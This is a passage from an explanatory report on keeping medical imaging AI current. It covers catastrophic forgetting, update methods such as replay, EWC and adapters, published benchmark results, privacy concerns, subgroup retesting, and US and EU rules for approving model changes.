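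If the software reports "glioblastoma", a doctor will assume the current definition, but the model learned to recognise tumours that look like glioblastoma under the microscope. The developer could fairly argue that the model still does what it learned to do if the software described its output as "looks like glioblastoma under the microscope".

A new head may not solve the problem, because the 2021 definition depends partly on genetic changes. A head can detect these only if they alter the tissue's appearance and the encoder preserves the difference. Otherwise, the software needs genetic test results as well as the slide. Relabelling the old slides also requires those results, and TCGA's original annotations lacked the IDH status of 121 tumours.

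## Updating a model: forgetting, retesting and approval

A new threshold sometimes fixes an outdated product, as it did for the Scottish mammography software. But new diseases and definitions usually require training on new data, which can make the model worse at tasks it used to do well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a developer who tests only the new task won't notice it.

### How training erases an ability

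Suppose a developer trains a model to detect pneumothorax, and it classifies 90% of the test X-rays correctly. The developer then trains the same model on rib fractures alone. It now gets 88% of the fracture images right but only 70% of the pneumothorax images. Forgetting is the drop on the earlier task after the later training:

$$F = a_{1,1} - a_{1,2} = 90 - 70 = 20 \text{ points}$$

Here $a_{1,1}$ is the accuracy on task 1 right after the model learned it, and $a_{1,2}$ is the accuracy on task 1 after the model learned task 2.

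Forgetting happens because the old and new tasks share weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a pneumothorax loss of $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$ and a fracture loss of $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 3)^2$. After training on pneumothorax, the weights are 1 and 0, and the pneumothorax loss is zero. Changing them to 1 and 2 would solve the fracture task without affecting the pneumothorax task. But the fracture loss depends equally on both weights, so ordinary training moves both by the same amount and stops at 2 and 1. This raises the pneumothorax loss to 1, and the fracture data contain no information that could have prevented the increase.

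### Retraining, replay and weight penalties

The most thorough update is to train a new model on the old and new data together. This can change any part of the model, including which details the encoder preserves, and it largely avoids forgetting because the old tasks stay in the training data. However, the developer must still have the old data and the right to use them. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. A developer who retrains after each of ten equal additions processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 portions of data, compared with 10 for training on each addition once.

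Replay keeps some old cases and mixes them with the new ones. It lets training change any weight, but it protects only the abilities that the stored cases require. If none of them shows a small pneumothorax, the model may lose the ability to detect one.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old cases. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

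Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight's value after the earlier training, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Software estimates $F_i$ by averaging the squared gradient for that weight over old cases, and the developer can then delete those cases. In the example, only the first weight matters for pneumothorax, so $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. Training now stops with the weights at 1 and 2, which solves both tasks.

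EWC can't resolve a real conflict between tasks. If detecting fractures required $\theta_1 = 3$, then with $\lambda = 1$ the weight would end up at 2, and the model would do both tasks imperfectly.

### Adding modules or current documents

A developer can also freeze the encoder and train a small module for each new task, such as a head or a LoRA addition. Switching the module off restores the old model exactly, so the old task can't deteriorate as long as the software picks the right module. A module that receives only the finished embedding can't recover details the encoder has discarded, but LoRA can because it changes the calculations inside the encoder.

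If a product writes recommendations, its language model can search a collection of current guidelines each time someone uses it. Replacing a document takes minutes and doesn't make the model forget anything. For example, access to the 2019 Lung-RADS rules could stop the software from recommending unnecessary early scans for nodules next to the boundary between two lobes. This works only if the image encoder can detect that a nodule touches the boundary.

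The language model also has to use the document correctly, and even GPT-5.6 Sol often gave incomplete advice when provided with the new evidence.

### Ten text tasks in eight orders

The broadest comparison of these methods used only text. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, trained a small language model on ten biomedical tasks, one after another, in eight orders. The tasks included answering research questions and identifying drug interactions. The table shows the published results averaged over the eight orders.

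| Method | Final accuracy, all tasks | Range across orders | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.5% | 19.4–36.2% | −46.1 |
| EWC | 48.1% | 41.3–56.2% | −26.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 59.1% | 51.9–69.9% | −16.6 |
| Replay | 60.3% | 58.1–63.6% | −10.7 |
| Replay with blocked updates (GEM) | 70.9% | 66.8–73.7% | −4.3 |
| Added modules (adapters) | 72.5% | 72.0–73.3% | Not reported |
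| Joint training on all ten tasks | 76.1% | 75.2–77.0% | Not applicable |

Replay's modest score is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers stored only five cases per task. GEM also stored five but blocked changes that would raise the loss on them, and it forgot much less. However, in a smaller comparison, GEM's accuracy fell from 69% on the original model to 38% on Qwen-0.6B, a different kind of language model, while the adapters' accuracy fell from 68% to 60%. Developers therefore can't assume that the best method for one model will be the best for another.

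EWC did worse than a simple penalty that treated every weight as equally important, so its estimates of importance did not help here.

Replay took roughly four to nine times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning. Joint training took about twice as much on the original model, but each task had at most 1,000 training examples. Retraining a foundation model on millions of images would take much more computing time.

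The models forgot the most on listing every topic of a scientific article. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right, which partly explains the large drop. Listing all the findings on an X-ray is a similar task, and an average over many tasks could hide a drop in performance on it.

### Updating imaging models

Harit, Prew and colleagues (2025), in *EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, combined EWC with replay of synthetic images. For each task, they trained a diffusion model on the real images and used its output in later training. The table shows their results on CheXpert.

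| Method | AUROC | Forgetting, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.802 | 26.9 |
| EWC | 0.824 | 19.4 |
| Replay of stored images (DER++) | 0.838 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion replay and EWC | 0.851 | 10.9 |
| Joint training | 0.869 | 0 |

The combined method recovered about three-quarters of the AUROC that ordinary fine-tuning lost relative to joint training. Its forgetting was 21% lower than DER++'s, but the paper incorrectly states that it was over 30% lower. Harit and colleagues describe using CheXpert's official validation set, which has only 234 images, so small differences in AUROC are uncertain. Their network was small and started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a medical foundation model.

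Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Forging a Dynamic Memory*, updated a foundation model, BiomedCLIP. Their method, PRIMED, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It retrieves published images and captions related to earlier tasks from a database of 18 million, and trains the updated model to match these images to captions as its previous version did. PRIMED uses the database only during training, not when someone uses the finished model.

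The researchers trained BiomedCLIP on nine sets of X-rays, pathology images and retinal photographs. When they grouped the sets by image type, PRIMED's final average accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained in alphabetical order, which mixed the image types, PRIMED reached 81.2% and ordinary fine-tuning 58.6%. A version of PRIMED that used a fixed selection of retrieved images reached 81.7% in the grouped order and 77.0% in the alphabetical order, so adapting the selection to each task helped mainly when the image types were mixed.

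PRIMED preserved performance on the tasks it had trained on better than it preserved BiomedCLIP's general abilities. In the mixed order, average accuracy on tasks it had not yet reached was 48.5%, compared with 57.5% for the original model. The test was easier than some clinical uses because the software identified the dataset each image came from, and the model had to choose only among that dataset's diagnoses.

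Qazi, Nwadike and colleagues (2025), in *UNICON*, added modules to a frozen model that had learned to classify chest CT scans. They used data from 488 patients with head and neck cancer to predict when the cancer would return and to outline tumours. They scored the predictions by how often the model correctly ranked which of two patients would relapse first. The adapted model scored 0.721 with both scans and patients' records, compared with 0.661 for an earlier method. It scored 0.686 with records alone and 0.626 with scans alone.

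In tumour outlining, overlap with the correct outline rose from 0.609 to 0.628 on CT, and to 0.657 when the model also received PET scans. The gain with PET reflects extra information as well as a better method. Qazi and colleagues report no score for the original chest task after the additions. Freezing the encoder protects that task in principle, but testing it would also show whether the software selects the right modules.

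### Why replay conflicts with privacy

Replay works best if the developer keeps old cases for as long as the product needs updates, but the GDPR generally requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it for its intended purpose. A hospital may also have shared its scans for one project only, or a patient may withdraw consent. Patients whose scans are kept probably also face a higher risk of membership inference, because the model trains on those scans again in every later update.

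Synthetic replay images avoid storing the originals, but the generator is still trained on real patients' scans. The medical diffusion models discussed earlier reproduced many of their training scans. If Harit and colleagues' generator did the same, a copy of a patient's scan could remain among the synthetic images after the hospital deleted the original. Harit and colleagues call the method privacy-preserving but do not test for memorization. A developer could train the generator with differential privacy, though the images would then be less realistic and might preserve the model's old abilities less well.

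Replay can also preserve mistakes. A developer who wants a model to learn the 2021 definition of glioblastoma has to relabel the stored slides first, or the model will keep learning the old definition from them. Synthetic slides are harder to relabel because they have no patient whose genetic test could supply the new label. The test labels need updating too, or the usual measure of forgetting will count every correctly revised diagnosis as forgetting.

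### A new encoder under old heads

Updating an encoder can break a head that nobody has changed. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for fluid around the lung and the second for lung opacity, and a head uses the first number as its fluid score. A newly trained encoder might record the same information in the opposite order. An X-ray with a lot of fluid and no opacity would then change from (3, 0) to (0, 3), and its fluid score would fall from 3 to 0. The old head would be measuring opacity instead of fluid, and retraining it on the new embeddings would fix the problem.

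A slight change after fine-tuning is harder to notice than such a large failure. If the update raises every score by the same amount, as in group B of the earlier worked example, false alarms can double without any change in AUROC.

The amount of retesting therefore depends on what changed. A new threshold changes one finding's error rates but not its AUROC. A new head on a frozen encoder affects only that head's output. A new encoder affects every head and threshold built on it, which could mean retesting sixteen findings if Aidoc's three devices share one model.

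### What to test again

Developers should run the old and new versions on the same images, because averages can hide new errors on patients the old version got right. Aidoc's software found 127 of 134 cases of pneumothorax at its default threshold. An updated version that found 128 might have detected five of the seven cases the old version missed, but missed four that the old version detected. If all four came from women or from one scanner, the update may have made detection worse for that group even though the average improved.

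Each patient group needs its own test for sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration. With sixteen findings and eight groups, each measure requires 128 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about six will signal a drop even if the update changed nothing. In small groups, a test can also easily miss a real drop. With 100 positive images and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points in either direction. The developer can reduce both problems by deciding beforehand how large a drop would be unacceptable and collecting enough images to rule out a drop that large.

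After an update, a model's robustness needs retesting on the same tissue or patients scanned on different machines. Better robustness can come with worse results on other measures, as when SPECTRA worsened the calibration of some pathology encoders.

The developer needs to retest privacy after an update because the update may have used new patients' data and trained again on old patients' data. The developer also has to consider an attacker who can compare the old and new versions. Suppose the model's confidence in one patient's diagnosis rises from 80% to 99% after an update, but rises only to 85% for similar X-rays. That difference suggests the patient's X-ray was in the new training data.

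### US rules: approving changes in advance

In the US, a developer first submitting a device to the FDA can also ask the agency to approve future updates through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The agency's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it reissued in August of that year.

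The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the testing protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA expects the protocol to keep the device safe and effective for all its intended patients, which gives developers a reason to include subgroup tests. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may propose another approach that complies with the law. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some changes still require a new submission.

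A plan suits changes that developers can foresee. For example, a company could commit to retraining a pneumothorax head when hospitals install new X-ray machines, and to releasing the retrained head only if sensitivity stays above a stated minimum in every patient group. No company could have written a specific plan for COVID-19 in 2019. Updating an encoder that several products share is also hard to plan for, because each product would need its own authorised plan or a new submission.

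Products that consult current guidelines raise another problem, because their advice can change even when the model hasn't. The FDA has no separate rules for generative devices yet, and its August discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to do so.

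### European rules: device law now, the AI Act later

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already governs updates. An independent assessor, called a notified body, certifies most AI imaging devices. The manufacturer generally needs the assessor's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and documented for the first assessment. This exemption is similar to the US approach, but neither it nor the requirement applies to makers of medical devices yet.

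The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the EU governments' final vote, reports that the amendments delay the high-risk rules for AI in products until 2 August 2028. They also create a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones. The announcement lists no change to the rule on substantial modifications.

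Device law itself may change sooner. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying it, partly by ending the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the proposal in December 2026. If the cycle ends, Europe will depend more on manufacturers' monitoring and assessors' other checks to catch a model that has gone out of date.
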